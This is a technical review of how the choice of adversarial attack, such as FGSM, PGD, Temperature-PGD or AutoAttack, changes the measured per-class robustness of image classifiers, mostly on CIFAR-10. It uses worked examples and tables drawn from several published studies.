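| Horse | 87.6 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Frog | 87.8 | 73.0 | 56.9 | 57.0 | 59.3 |
| Bird | 70.9 | 49.7 | 46.4 | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| Dog | 70.0 | 52.8 | 61.7 | 46.5 | 43.9 |
| Deer | 78.2 | 55.8 | 49.1 | 43.0 | 40.6 |
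| Cat | 68.0 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 38.5 | 29.4 |
| Average | 82.0 | 66.9 | 64.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Class gap | 24.2 | 44.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 51.1 |

On average, PGD was the strongest of the five attacks against all four classifiers. It even beat the margin-loss attack, although Croce and Hein had found on 43 networks that PGD becomes stronger when it uses the margin loss. The margin-loss attack of Tian and colleagues uses a different search method, which was evidently less effective, so the loss alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

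### Which ranks depend on the attack

Cat is the weakest class and car the strongest in all twenty rankings. Tian and colleagues conclude that the dataset strongly influences how robust each class is relative to the others. Benz and colleagues found similar class profiles across network designs, which supports this conclusion.

Some of the twenty results are very close, though. Cat is behind bird by 5 pictures in 1,000 in the TRADES model under the margin-loss attack, and car is ahead of ship by 1 picture in 1,000 in the Mądry model under the transfer attack. The results are also far from independent, because the four networks share a design, a training set and a general training method. *GF-Score*, which uses certified scores that do not rely on any attack, found that cat was the weakest class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models and car the strongest in only 10, so cat's place at the bottom is better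 established than car's at the top.

The second-weakest class depends on the attack. In the Mądry model, it is dog under FGSM, the transfer attack and the margin-loss attack, but deer under PGD and the query-based attack. In the TRADES model, it is dog under the transfer attack and bird under the other four. A developer who wanted to protect the two weakest classes of the Mądry model would choose cat and dog after an FGSM test, but cat and deer after a PGD test.

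In the Mądry model, deer's lead over dog shrinks as the gradient attacks get stronger, from 9.7 points under the transfer attack to 4.8 under FGSM and 0.5 under the margin-loss attack. Under PGD, deer is 1.9 points behind. Xu and colleagues' network showed a similar reversal, with deer ahead of dog on clean pictures and behind it under PGD-20. A weak attack ranks these two classes much as a test on clean pictures would.

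### Whether stronger attacks gain mostly on weak classes

Tian and colleagues call a class vulnerable if its accuracy is below the average. They claim in their abstract that stronger attacks do better mainly because they succeed more often on vulnerable classes, and they designed a version of PGD with a temperature factor to exploit this. Their own figures allow a test of the claim. The next table gives the fall in accuracy from FGSM to PGD, first in points and then as a share of the pictures that survived FGSM:

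| Class | Mądry, points | Mądry, share of survivors | TRADES, points | TRADES, share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 16.2 | 39% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Deer | 17.5 | 32% | 15.2 | 27% |
| Dog | 10.8 | 22% | 8.9 | 17% |
| Bird | 12.8 | 25% | 11.9 | 24% |
| Frog | 16.5 | 22% | 13.7 | 19% |
| Horse | 13.0 | 18% | 9.9 | 13% |
| Ship | 15.4 | 20% | 8.9 | 11% |
| Plane | 9.9 | 13% | 9.7 | 13% |
| Truck | 11.7 | 15% | 9.7 | 13% |
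| Car | 9.6 | 12% | 5.3 | 6% |

In the Mądry model, cat and car fit the claim, losing 16.2 and 9.6 points. But ship and frog, which have above-average accuracy, lose 15.4 and 16.5 points, and dog, a vulnerable class, loses only 10.8.

Cat, deer, dog and bird are the vulnerable classes in all four models under both attacks. They make up 40% of the test pictures and account for 43% to 46% of the extra errors that PGD causes. This is slightly more than their share, but most of the extra errors are still in the stronger classes.

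The class gap gives a different impression because it depends on only two classes. It grows by 6.6 points in the Mądry model, but car happens to have the smallest loss of all ten classes.

The claim is better supported if the loss is measured as the share of images surviving FGSM that PGD then breaks. By this measure, cat, deer and bird have the three highest figures in both models, but dog still looks like one of the stronger classes, with a figure close to frog's. The class gap is a difference in percentage points, so it depends on the losses in points rather than these shares.

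Other changes of attack favour the claim more. Between the transfer attack and the query-based attack, about half of the extra errors in both models come from the four vulnerable classes. Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023), in *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, tested an ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD-20 and then with AutoAttack:

| | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Fall |
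|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all classes | 51.4% | 46.4% | 5.0 |
| Average of the two weakest | 24.0% | 14.7% | 9.4 |
| Weakest class | 23.5% | 12.6% | 10.9 |

By these figures, the other eight classes lost only about 4 points on average. The two weakest contain 20% of the pictures but account for 37% of the total fall. PGD's average error of 5 points hides its larger error on the weakest class, which looked almost twice as robust under PGD as under AutoAttack.

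### When a difference between two classes is safe

Since measured accuracy is the truly robust share plus the missed share, the difference between two classes P and Q under the same attack is

accuracy(P) − accuracy(Q) = [robust(P) − robust(Q)] + [missed(P) − missed(Q)]

Suppose P's measured accuracy is D points higher than Q's. P is the more robust class exactly when D is larger than missed(P) − missed(Q). If the missed shares are equal, the measured difference is correct, however large those shares are. For example, an attack that misses 20% of both classes makes both accuracies 20 points too high but doesn't change the difference between them.

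An attack's missed share can't be observed directly, but if a second attack on the same pictures lowers accuracy further, the first must have missed at least the difference. Against the Mądry model, FGSM missed at least 17.5% of deer and at least 10.8% of dogs. These minimums differ by 6.7 points, more than deer's 4.8-point lead over dog under FGSM. The order of the two classes under FGSM was therefore unreliable, and PGD reversed it.

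Two attacks of similar average strength can differ widely in their effect on a single class. The Mądry model's average accuracy was 5.0 points higher under the margin-loss attack than under PGD, but the difference was 12.4 points for cats and 0.1 for frogs. With the margin-loss attack alone, accuracy on cats would have appeared 19.8 points lower than on frogs, compared with 32.1 points lower under PGD.

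PGD also misses some successful attacks, and figures from Pethick and colleagues indicate that the share it misses can be uneven across classes. No class had an accuracy below 23.5% under PGD-20, so the class with the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack had at least 23.5% under PGD-20. PGD therefore missed successful attacks on at least 10.9% of that class. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell by at most 4.4 points from PGD-20 to AutoAttack.

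With errors of that size, the order of bird, dog and deer in the Mądry model is uncertain even under PGD, since the three are within 2.4 points of each other. But cat could be more robust than car only if PGD overestimated car's robustness by over 46 points more than cat's, and none of these comparisons shows a difference close to that.

### Why the class gap can widen and then close

As the budget grows, every class eventually falls to zero, but not at the same speed. Take a weak class with 80% clean accuracy, whose correctly classified pictures have distances to the decision boundary spread evenly between 0 and 8/255. A strong class has 96% clean accuracy and distances spread evenly up to 16/255. A perfect attack, one that misses nothing, would give these accuracies:

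| Budget | Weak class | Strong class | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 96% | 16 |
| 4/255 | 40% | 72% | 32 |
| 8/255 | 0% | 48% | 48 |
| 12/255 | 0% | 24% | 24 |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap widens as long as each increase in the budget causes more new errors in the weak class than in the strong one. Once the weak class's accuracy reaches zero, only the strong class's accuracy can fall, and the gap narrows. The networks are the same in every row, so a gap of 16 points and a gap of 48 can both correctly describe one model, depending on the attack.

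At the usual budgets, robust CIFAR-10 networks are near the turning point, where the gap between classes stops growing and starts to shrink. When Pethick and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 12/255 in both training and testing, average accuracy fell from 51.4% to 40.5% and the weakest class fell from 23.5% to 9.3%. That class can lose at most another 9.3 points, far less than the 40.5 the average can still lose. Undefended networks pass the turning point at much smaller budgets. Pethick and colleagues also found uneven class accuracies when they attacked a network with ordinary training at several budgets. Xu and colleagues recorded no gap for such a network at 8/255 because that budget is far past its turning point.

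As an attack gets stronger at a fixed budget, the measured gap between classes settles at its true value rather than at zero, but it can overshoot on the way. Suppose 10% of a weak class and 40% of a strong class are truly robust, so the true gap is 30 points. A crude attack misses 35% of the weak class and 30% of the strong one, which gives measured accuracies of 45% and 70% and a gap of 25 points. A better attack misses only 3% of the weak class but 18% of the strong one, so the accuracies fall to 13% and 58% and the gap widens to 45 points. An excellent attack misses none of the weak class and 2% of the strong one, which brings the gap back to 32 points.

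A larger gap under a stronger attack is therefore not necessarily closer to the truth, but it probably is for the models of Tian and colleagues. PGD gives the largest gap in three of the four models and ties with the query-based attack in the Mądry model. The further falls that Pethick and colleagues measured under AutoAttack were also concentrated in the weak classes.

### Two attacks can agree on the wrong order

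Two attacks can agree on which of two classes is more robust and both be wrong. Suppose each class has ten pictures. In class P, attack A breaks pictures 1 to 5 and attack B breaks pictures 4 to 7. In class Q, both attacks break pictures 1 to 6. Each attack alone breaks fewer pictures in P than in Q, but together they break seven in P and six in Q.

| | Class P | Class Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under A | 50% | 40% |
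| Accuracy under B | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy when either attack counts | 30% | 40% |

Q looks weaker than P under attack A and under attack B. But an attacker who can try both will break seven pictures in P and only six in Q, so P is the weaker class. In P, B breaks pictures 6 and 7, which A fails to break, and A breaks pictures 1 to 3, which B fails to break. In Q, both attacks break the same six pictures. Taking the lower of the two accuracies for each class does not show that P is weaker, because P's is still 50%.

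*New CleverHans Feature* calculates how much people can understate a model's error rate by reporting only the most successful attack. If there are as many attacks as pictures, and each breaks a different one, the best single attack has an error rate of 1 divided by the number of pictures, but the combined error rate is 100%. With 1,000 pictures, a class that an attacker can break completely would have a reported accuracy of 99.9%.

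Tian and colleagues report each attack separately, and the combined results cannot be reconstructed from class accuracies alone. A class's combined accuracy can be no higher than its lowest entry in the tables, but it may be a good deal lower. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to combine attacks picture by picture for this reason. They also warn against statements of the form "A is more robust than B against one attack, and B more robust than A against another", especially when one of the attacks is weak. Their warning concerns defences, but it applies equally to comparisons between classes such as dog and frog. They add that in practice the best single attack often comes very close to the combined result. In Croce and Hein's test of the original Mądry network, for example, AutoAttack lowered average accuracy by only 0.24 points more than the best of its four parts. That average does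 not show how the extra errors were distributed over the classes.

By 2026 some researchers were combining far larger collections of attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the network, and keeps the smallest one that any attack finds for each picture. One set of runs then gives a curve of accuracy at every budget. Curves for different models can cross, so which model is more robust can depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues used budgets other than RobustBench's, nearly every defence changed rank under AutoAttack. Under the Euclidean norm, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by five places or more.

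Scionis and colleagues compare whole models rather than classes, but the curves of two classes can cross in the same way. In the network of Xu and colleagues, the curves for deer and dog cross somewhere between budgets of 0 and 8/255. The curve obtained from a collection of attacks remains an upper limit on robustness, however many attacks the collection includes.

### How much of the difference is chance

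Tian and colleagues ran the margin-loss and query-based attacks on a random sample of 2,000 test pictures, 200 from each class, because both attacks are slow. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pictures is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an accuracy near 50% on 200 pictures is 3.5 points. A difference between two classes includes the error in each, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, or 5 points with 200 pictures per class. By the usual rule of two standard errors, two classes need to be about 10 points apart before their order is reasonably certain. Cat, dog, deer and bird are all within 5.3 points of each other in the margin-loss column for the Mądry model, so that column gives little evidence about which of them is weakest.

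The exact sample sizes are somewhat uncertain, because any accuracy measured on 200 pictures must be a multiple of 0.5%, and many of the query-based figures are not. If the aim is only to estimate how an attack would have done on all 1,000 test pictures of a class, the error for a random 200 is a little smaller, at 3.2 points.

The largest reversal between PGD and the query-based attack is between dog and frog in the TRADES model. Dog is 15.4 points behind frog under PGD but 4.8 points ahead under the query-based attack. The standard error of that lead is 4.9 points, so the lead could easily be chance. However, the range of two standard errors around it runs from 5 points behind to about 15 points ahead. The 15.4-point deficit is far outside that range, so the query-based attack clearly does not reproduce the large gap found under PGD.

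This pair deserves a little suspicion because it is the most extreme of the 45 possible pairs in each of four models, and the most extreme of many noisy results tends to be exaggerated. Still, the two differences are 20.2 points apart, nearly four standard errors, and the other models show the same tendency. Compared with PGD, the query-based attack did worst on dog in three of the four models, with accuracies 10 to 18 points higher, and did best on frog in all four, nearly matching or slightly beating PGD. This agreement is weaker evidence if all four tests used the same 200 dogs, because an unusually easy set would have raised the dog figure in every model.

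Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, and using more test pictures does not remove this variation. Pethick and colleagues trained the same network three times from different random starting points. Under PGD-20, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for average accuracy and 2.5 points for the accuracy of the weakest class. A difference of two or three points between the weakest classes of two defences may therefore be due to chance if each defence was trained only once. The fall from 23.5% to 12.6% under AutoAttack does not come from this variation, because both attacks ran on the same trained network.

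### Class rankings in satellite and aerial pictures

The consistent order of the CIFAR-10 classes may not generalize. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, August 2026) studied networks that compare two satellite or aerial pictures of the same place, mark which pixels have changed, and name the land cover before and after, such as cropland that has become buildings. It covered six networks and four datasets, and found no class ranking that held across all of them.

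The attack was PGD with ten steps and a budget of 2/255 on each picture. Success was the relative fall in a class's F-score, a measure that is high only if the network finds most pixels of the class and rarely applies the label to others. On JL1, a dataset of farming areas, the falls for two classes were:

| Network | Cropland | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | 96.2% | 81.9% |
| EGMSNet | 94.3% | 81.1% |
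| BGSNet | 46.7% | 86.3% |
| CPGNet | 42.6% | 61.5% |
| ChangeMamba | 40.7% | 69.8% |
| FoBa | 17.4% | 84.5% |

Cropland is the more vulnerable class in the first two networks and the less vulnerable one in the other four. Its clean F-score was between 29 and 31 in all six networks, so differences in clean results for cropland cannot explain this. The first two are convolutional networks and the rest use newer designs, but two networks are too few to attribute the difference to design.

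These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues. The four CIFAR-10 networks had the same design and were all adversarially trained, while Yu and colleagues tested six quite different networks without adversarial training. A class's rank also depends on which other classes it can be confused with, and these differ between datasets. The class results show that the order changes with the network and the dataset, but they cannot show whether it changes with the attack, because they all come from PGD.

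Yu and colleagues warn against treating a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness when a class is rare or the network already handles it badly. In one of the urban datasets, HRSCD4 had an F-score of zero for bridges before any attack. Bridges appear in fewer than one in 200 changes in that dataset. The attack success rate for bridges was also zero, because the network had no correct answers for an attack to change.

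## Why a weak attack flatters some classes more than others

The share PGD misses differs from class to class, and Tian and colleagues found a simple way to reduce it. Their version, Temperature-PGD, divides the network's scores by a constant T, the temperature, before computing the softmax probabilities and the cross-entropy loss. Because they use temperatures below 1, this enlarges the scores by a factor of 1/T, called the scale here. The network's predictions don't change. Against one CIFAR-10 model, Temperature-PGD lowered measured robust accuracy by 3.6 points for horses and 24.9 points for deer.

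Temperature-PGD helps when a network's scores are too close together. Overconfident networks, whose scores are so far apart that the gradient vanishes, need the opposite treatment.

### A pull towards every rival class

Because the probabilities add up to one, the true class's coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient, p(y) − 1, is minus the sum of the p(i) over the wrong classes. Splitting up the true class's term accordingly gives the form that Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, derive:

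∇L = Σ p(i) · [∇z(i) − ∇z(y)], with the sum over all wrong classes i

Each bracket is the direction in which rival i gains on the true class fastest. The gradient is therefore a sum of pulls, one towards each rival, weighted by that rival's probability. With scale s, the share of the total weight that goes to rival i is

share(i) = exp(s · z(i)) / Σ exp(s · z(k)), with the sum over all wrong classes k

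The true class's score no longer appears, so the shares depend only on the differences between the rivals' scores. Scaling also multiplies the whole gradient by s, but this doesn't change the gradient's signs, so PGD's steps stay the same.

Suppose the true class has a score of 1.0, the nearest rival 0.8, the next 0.6 and the other seven classes 0. The pull then divides as follows:

| Scale | Nearest rival | Second rival | Other seven together |
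|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary PGD) | 20% | 16% | 63% |
| 2 | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| 5 | 67% | 25% | 9% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% |

At scale 1, most of the gradient's weight falls on the seven classes with the lowest scores. As the scale grows, nearly all of that weight shifts to the highest-scoring wrong class, and the attack approaches PGD on the margin loss.

Spreading the pull across rival classes weakens the attack when the rivals pull in different directions. Suppose that raising one pixel value moves the nearest rival closer to the true class at a rate of 1, but moves each of the other eight further behind at a rate of 0.3. At scale 1, the nearest rival has a weight of 0.20 and the others share 0.80, so the sum is 0.20 × 1 − 0.80 × 0.3, or about −0.04. PGD therefore lowers the pixel by a full step, which moves the image away from the class it had the best chance of reaching. At scale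 10 the sum is about 0.84, and PGD raises the pixel. If all the rivals pull the same way, the scale makes no difference. If the nearest rival is out of reach within the budget, concentrating on it can make the attack worse. The margin loss has the same weakness.

### Results for four robust models

Tian and colleagues ran the attack with 20 steps on the same four CIFAR-10 models as in their comparison of five attacks. They tried scales of 2, 5, 10 and 50 and reported the most successful one for each model, plus a second for the model with hypersphere embedding (HE). The table gives the change in robust accuracy from ordinary PGD-20, in percentage points:

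| Class | Mądry, scale 2 | TRADES, scale 5 | MART, scale 5 | HE, scale 5 | HE, scale 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | −2.8 | −5.0 | −10.2 | −4.8 | −24.9 |
| Cat | −0.1 | −3.2 | −9.1 | −5.1 | −16.9 |
| Frog | −0.8 | −3.3 | −4.5 | −4.7 | −11.4 |
| Dog | −0.1 | −0.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 | −9.9 |
| Bird | −0.3 | −1.1 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −7.7 |
| Car | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| Truck | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
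| Ship | −0.1 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −2.4 | −7.0 |
| Plane | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.8 | −2.5 | −6.7 |
| Horse | +0.3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| All ten | −0.3 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −3.4 | −10.3 |

The Mądry model's measured robustness drops only slightly, and the deer class accounts for most of that drop. In the MART model, the cat and deer classes together account for half of the total drop.

When the sharpened version of PGD replaces the ordinary one, the HE model goes from the most robust of the four, at 60.7%, to the least robust, at 50.4%. Its accuracy on cats drops from 34.5% to 17.6%, well below the Mądry model's 25.2%. Of every 1,000 deer images, 479 survived ordinary PGD and 230 survived the sharpened version, so the sharpened attack broke more than half of the deer images that had looked robust.

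Temperature-PGD also changes how the models rank by class gap. Under ordinary PGD, MART had the smallest gap (42.6 points) and HE the next smallest (44.8). Under Temperature-PGD, the Mądry model has the smallest (46.8) and HE the largest (54.1). Deer also becomes the second-weakest class in all four models, though under ordinary PGD it was ahead of bird in the TRADES and HE models.

These results support Tian and colleagues' claim about vulnerable classes better than their comparison of FGSM with PGD did. Bird, cat, deer and dog account for 58% of the extra errors in the TRADES and HE models and 64% in MART, compared with at most 46% in the FGSM and PGD comparison.

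In the two HE columns, the class gap grows by only 0.6 points at scale 5, where the losses are fairly even, but by 9.3 points at scale 50. HE's scores are so close together that a scale of 5 leaves the pull spread across rivals. If two rivals' scores differ by 0.1, the higher one gets 1.6 times the weight of the other at scale 5 and 148 times at scale 50.

Picking the best scale after seeing the results is legitimate for an upper limit, but Tian and colleagues picked one scale for each model, and another might have worked better for particular classes. They did not combine the results of the runs for each picture. For HE, the best scale was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done more damage. The Mądry model's 0.3 points are small enough that they could come from taking the best of four random runs.

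The experiment covers only CIFAR-10 and does not include AutoAttack. It also lacks an obvious control, PGD on the margin loss itself. The earlier comparison included a margin-loss attack, but with a less effective search. That attack left the HE model at 63.6%, 13 points above the figure for Temperature-PGD, although the two objectives should be nearly the same at scale 50.

### How flat each class's confidence is

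Tian and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to how flat the network's probabilities are. They compute the variance of the ten probabilities for each picture, then average it over the class. The variance is 0 if all ten probabilities are equal and 0.09 if the network is certain of one class. For the worked example above, it is about 0.002 at scale 1.

In all four models, the animal classes had flatter probabilities than the vehicles. Deer had the flattest and cat the second flattest, and these two classes also lost the most in MART and in HE at scale 50. The HE model's probabilities were much flatter overall than the others, and the Mądry model's were steeper. Tian and colleagues reason that images from weak classes lie closer to the decision boundary, where confidence is smoother.

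This convincingly explains the differences between models, since Temperature-PGD changes only the sharpness of the probabilities. The evidence on classes is weaker because it is a correlation across ten classes, and closeness to the boundary, rather than flatness, might explain it. A class with many pictures that ordinary PGD almost pushed across the boundary will lose more accuracy under any improved attack. Horse also fits the pattern poorly, because it is an animal but lost less accuracy than any of the vehicles in the HE model.

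The measure also doesn't quite match the mechanism, because it includes the true class. A picture with 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the nine rivals scores 0.073, which counts as steep, yet the rivals are level and each gets a ninth of the pull. A picture with 50% for the true class and 50% for one rival scores 0.04, which counts as flatter, although that rival gets the entire pull. Measuring the spread among the rivals alone would have been a better test.

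### Why hypersphere embedding produces flat scores

The HE model's flatness follows from its design. Pang and colleagues scale the network's features and each class's weight vector to length one, so a class's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1. No class can therefore be more than e², or about 7.4, times as probable as another. With ten classes, the true class can reach at most 45% probability, and the nearest rival can account for at most 48% of the pull toward the wrong classes.

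Training subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the true class's cosine, then multiplies the cosines by 15. The finished network's output includes neither adjustment, so an attack on that output uses much flatter probabilities than the network had in training.

Pang and colleagues checked for this problem themselves by running PGD on the training loss, with the factor of 15 and the margin restored:

| | PGD-20 | PGD-500 |
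|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.97% | 51.63% |
| With HE, attack on the output | 59.36% | 57.59% |
| With HE, attack on the training loss | 55.25% | 52.54% |

HE's advantage over ordinary adversarial training shrank from more than five points to about one under the stronger attack. Some real benefit may remain, but the main results table used the weaker attack.

Later tests differ on how much PGD overstates HE's robustness. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) lists a larger HE network whose published accuracy of 62.14% fell to 55.33% under PGD on the margin loss and to 53.74% under AutoAttack. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a much smaller drop for another HE network, from 52.87% under PGD to 51.09% under AutoAttack. One possible reason is that the scores attacked in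 this second test already included the factor of 15.

### Other training methods that flatten the scores

Ma, Huang and colleagues also produced flat scores deliberately, using label smoothing. This common technique trains the network towards a softened label that gives every wrong class the same small probability. They trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with and without it, and compared PGD with a stronger attack of their own:

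| Training | PGD | Their attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Smoothing raised the adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD by almost six points but hardly changed its accuracy under the stronger attack. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished defences, because those differ in many ways.

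They explain that the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the strongest rival's score and one that lowers the true class's score. If one part's gradient is much larger, it can steer the attack in a poor direction. Their attack therefore uses only one part for the first 20 steps, switching parts from one restart to the next, and the full margin loss for the remaining 80.

When the rival classes have similar scores, their gradients partly cancel in the cross-entropy gradient, so the attack mostly lowers the true class's score. On four models with strongly imbalanced gradients, PGD on cross-entropy did almost exactly as well as PGD that only lowered that score.

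Sharpening would probably not have been enough for those models. One of them, trained with adversarial interpolation, had 73.05% accuracy under PGD and 73.12% under the margin-loss version, but the two-stage attack reduced its accuracy to 45.07%. Since a high scale only makes cross-entropy behave roughly like the margin loss, it would have missed most of that drop.

Sharpening can even make an attack much weaker, as Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found. They studied GAIRAT, a method that gives more weight in training to pictures near the decision boundary. They compared published PGD-20 results for three CIFAR-10 models with PGD-20 at scale 10:

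| Model | Ordinary PGD-20 | PGD-20 at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |
| Public model of Mądry and colleagues | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |

The attack gained ten points on GAIRAT but lost six on the second model and 22 on the third, which was trained on milder adversarial examples. Hitaj and colleagues tried scales from 0.01 to 100 and found that 10 worked best on GAIRAT and 1 on the other two models. They attribute the losses to weaker gradients. Tian and colleagues' table leaves out the scales that worked less well, so it cannot show such failures.

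GAIRAT's scores are very close together. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured the true class's lead over its strongest rival on attacked training images. The average lead was 3.66 with ordinary adversarial training, 3.46 with MART and only 0.26 with GAIRAT. A small lead therefore probably doesn't explain why PGD overstates MART's robustness. The pull depends on how far apart the rivals' scores are, which Kanai and colleagues did not measure.

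One study confirmed that PGD overstates MART's robustness. On a ResNet-18, MART had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under PGD with 100 steps (54.0% to 52.5%). It had lower accuracy when PGD used the margin loss (48.7% to 50.0%) and under AutoAttack (46.9% to 48.0%). The researchers also tried scaled PGD on their own defence, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy further. Tian and colleagues' 50.4% for the HE model may therefore be too high as well.

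### Evidence by class from the margin loss and AutoAttack

The papers on label smoothing, GAIRAT and MART report only averages over the classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also gives the accuracy of the weakest class, under PGD with 100 steps, a margin-loss attack with 30 steps, and AutoAttack. It does not test scaling, but the change from cross-entropy to the margin loss is close to what a high scale does. In this selection of its results, each cell gives the average accuracy and then that of the weakest class, in per cent:

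| Dataset, network and training | PGD-100 | Margin loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial | 49.6 / 22.0 | 49.9 / 22.4 | 47.0 / 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, CFOL | 47.5 / 32.3 | 46.0 / 25.6 | 43.0 / 22.1 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network, ordinary adversarial | 48.8 / 23.3 | 50.2 / 25.4 | 47.5 / 22.3 |
| STL-10, ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial | 36.9 / 12.1 | 35.5 / 7.6 | 33.9 / 5.8 |
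| SVHN, ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial | 53.2 / 35.8 | 51.6 / 36.8 | 47.3 / 31.9 |

With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, switching to the margin loss lowered neither average accuracy nor weakest-class accuracy, much as sharpening had almost no effect on the Mądry model. CFOL, a training method by Pethick and colleagues that gives weak classes extra weight, behaves more like MART and HE. The margin loss lowered its average accuracy by only 1.4 points but its weakest-class accuracy by 6.7. Under AutoAttack, the drop for the weakest class reached 10.2 points, which removed most of CFOL's apparent advantage over ordinary adversarial training on that class.

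PGD sometimes overstates the robustness of the weakest class by less than it overstates the average. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, the weakest class's measured robustness fell by 1.0 point when AutoAttack replaced PGD, slightly less than the average. On SVHN, it fell by 3.9 points while the average fell by 5.9. It also fell by less than the average with four of the six other training methods tested on SVHN.

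## Which class an attacked image is pushed into

A class's robust accuracy is the share of its images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. It doesn't show which classes the network assigns to the rest. Two classes can both have 50% robust accuracy even though one class's misclassified images all go to a single similar class and the other's are spread across every other class. Running a targeted attack on each image once for every wrong class distinguishes these cases, whereas an untargeted attack usually ends in a wrong class that is easy to reach.

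In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every target class and keeping the closest result. PGD on the cross-entropy loss only approximates that search, because each step combines directions towards all the other classes and the image may not end up in the nearest one.

### How to read a table of sources and targets

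Running a targeted attack on every pair of classes gives a table with a row for each source (the image's true class) and a column for each target. In this invented example, each cell is the smallest budget, in units of 1/255, that makes the model classify an image of the source class as the target class. For simplicity, all images of a class behave alike.

| Source | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Easiest | Average | Hardest |
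|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Q | 5 | 6 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| R | 8 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

P is the weakest class if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, Q if the target is picked at random, and R if the target is the hardest class to reach. An untargeted test with a budget of 4/255 would cause every image of P to be misclassified, but no image of Q or R. The table's columns show that X is the easiest class to reach from all three source classes.

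Many published tables give success rates instead of budgets. The rates in a row can add up to more than 100%, because a targeted attack may turn the same cat into a dog, a frog and a deer. An untargeted attack gives a confusion matrix, which counts each image once, under the class it ended in. A low number in a confusion matrix therefore does not show that a class is hard to reach, because another class may have been easier.

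Carlini and Wagner reported results for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest, using networks without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their infinity-norm attack needed an average change of 2.3/255 for the easiest target, 3.3/255 for a random one and 4.8/255 for the hardest. The choice of target also affected how attacks compared. On MNIST, with no limit on the size of the change, FGSM reached the easiest target for every digit, a random target for 42% and the hardest target for none, while their own attack always succeeded. Testing every target takes nine attacks per image when there are ten classes. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they sampled 100 targets.

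The classes that are easy to push images out of can differ from those that are easy to push images into. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) tried to turn each of 10,000 MNIST test digits into each of the nine other digits, changing up to 14.5% of the pixels, and succeeded in 97% of cases. The digits 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, but 1 and 7 were very hard.

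The attack itself may explain part of this pattern. It could only brighten pixels, so it could add strokes to a white digit on a black background but not erase them. That makes it easier to turn a 1 into an 8 than the reverse. However, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) found a similar preference with untargeted FGSM, which can also darken pixels. FGSM turned 52% of the 1s into 8s, 12% into 2s and 9% into 3s.

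Which cells matter depends on the use, and in malware detection it may be only one. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) therefore assigns a cost to every pair of source and target classes. In the simplest version, the cost is 1 for pairs that matter and 0 for the rest. An image counts as robust if no permitted change can move it into a class that matters, so the same network can be robust for one use but not for another.

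### Where attacked cats end up

Tian and colleagues published confusion matrices for robust networks on their six datasets. The matrices were roughly symmetrical, meaning that networks confused similar classes about equally often in both directions, as Benz and colleagues had found for cats and dogs. In SVHN, networks often confused the digits 6 and 8. In STL-10, they almost never classified attacked images of dogs as trucks.

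They give exact counts for cats in CIFAR-10, using 20 steps of their sharpened PGD against the TRADES model from their comparison of five attacks.

| Network's answer | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Plane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Car | 4 | 16 |
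| Ship | 6 | 14 |

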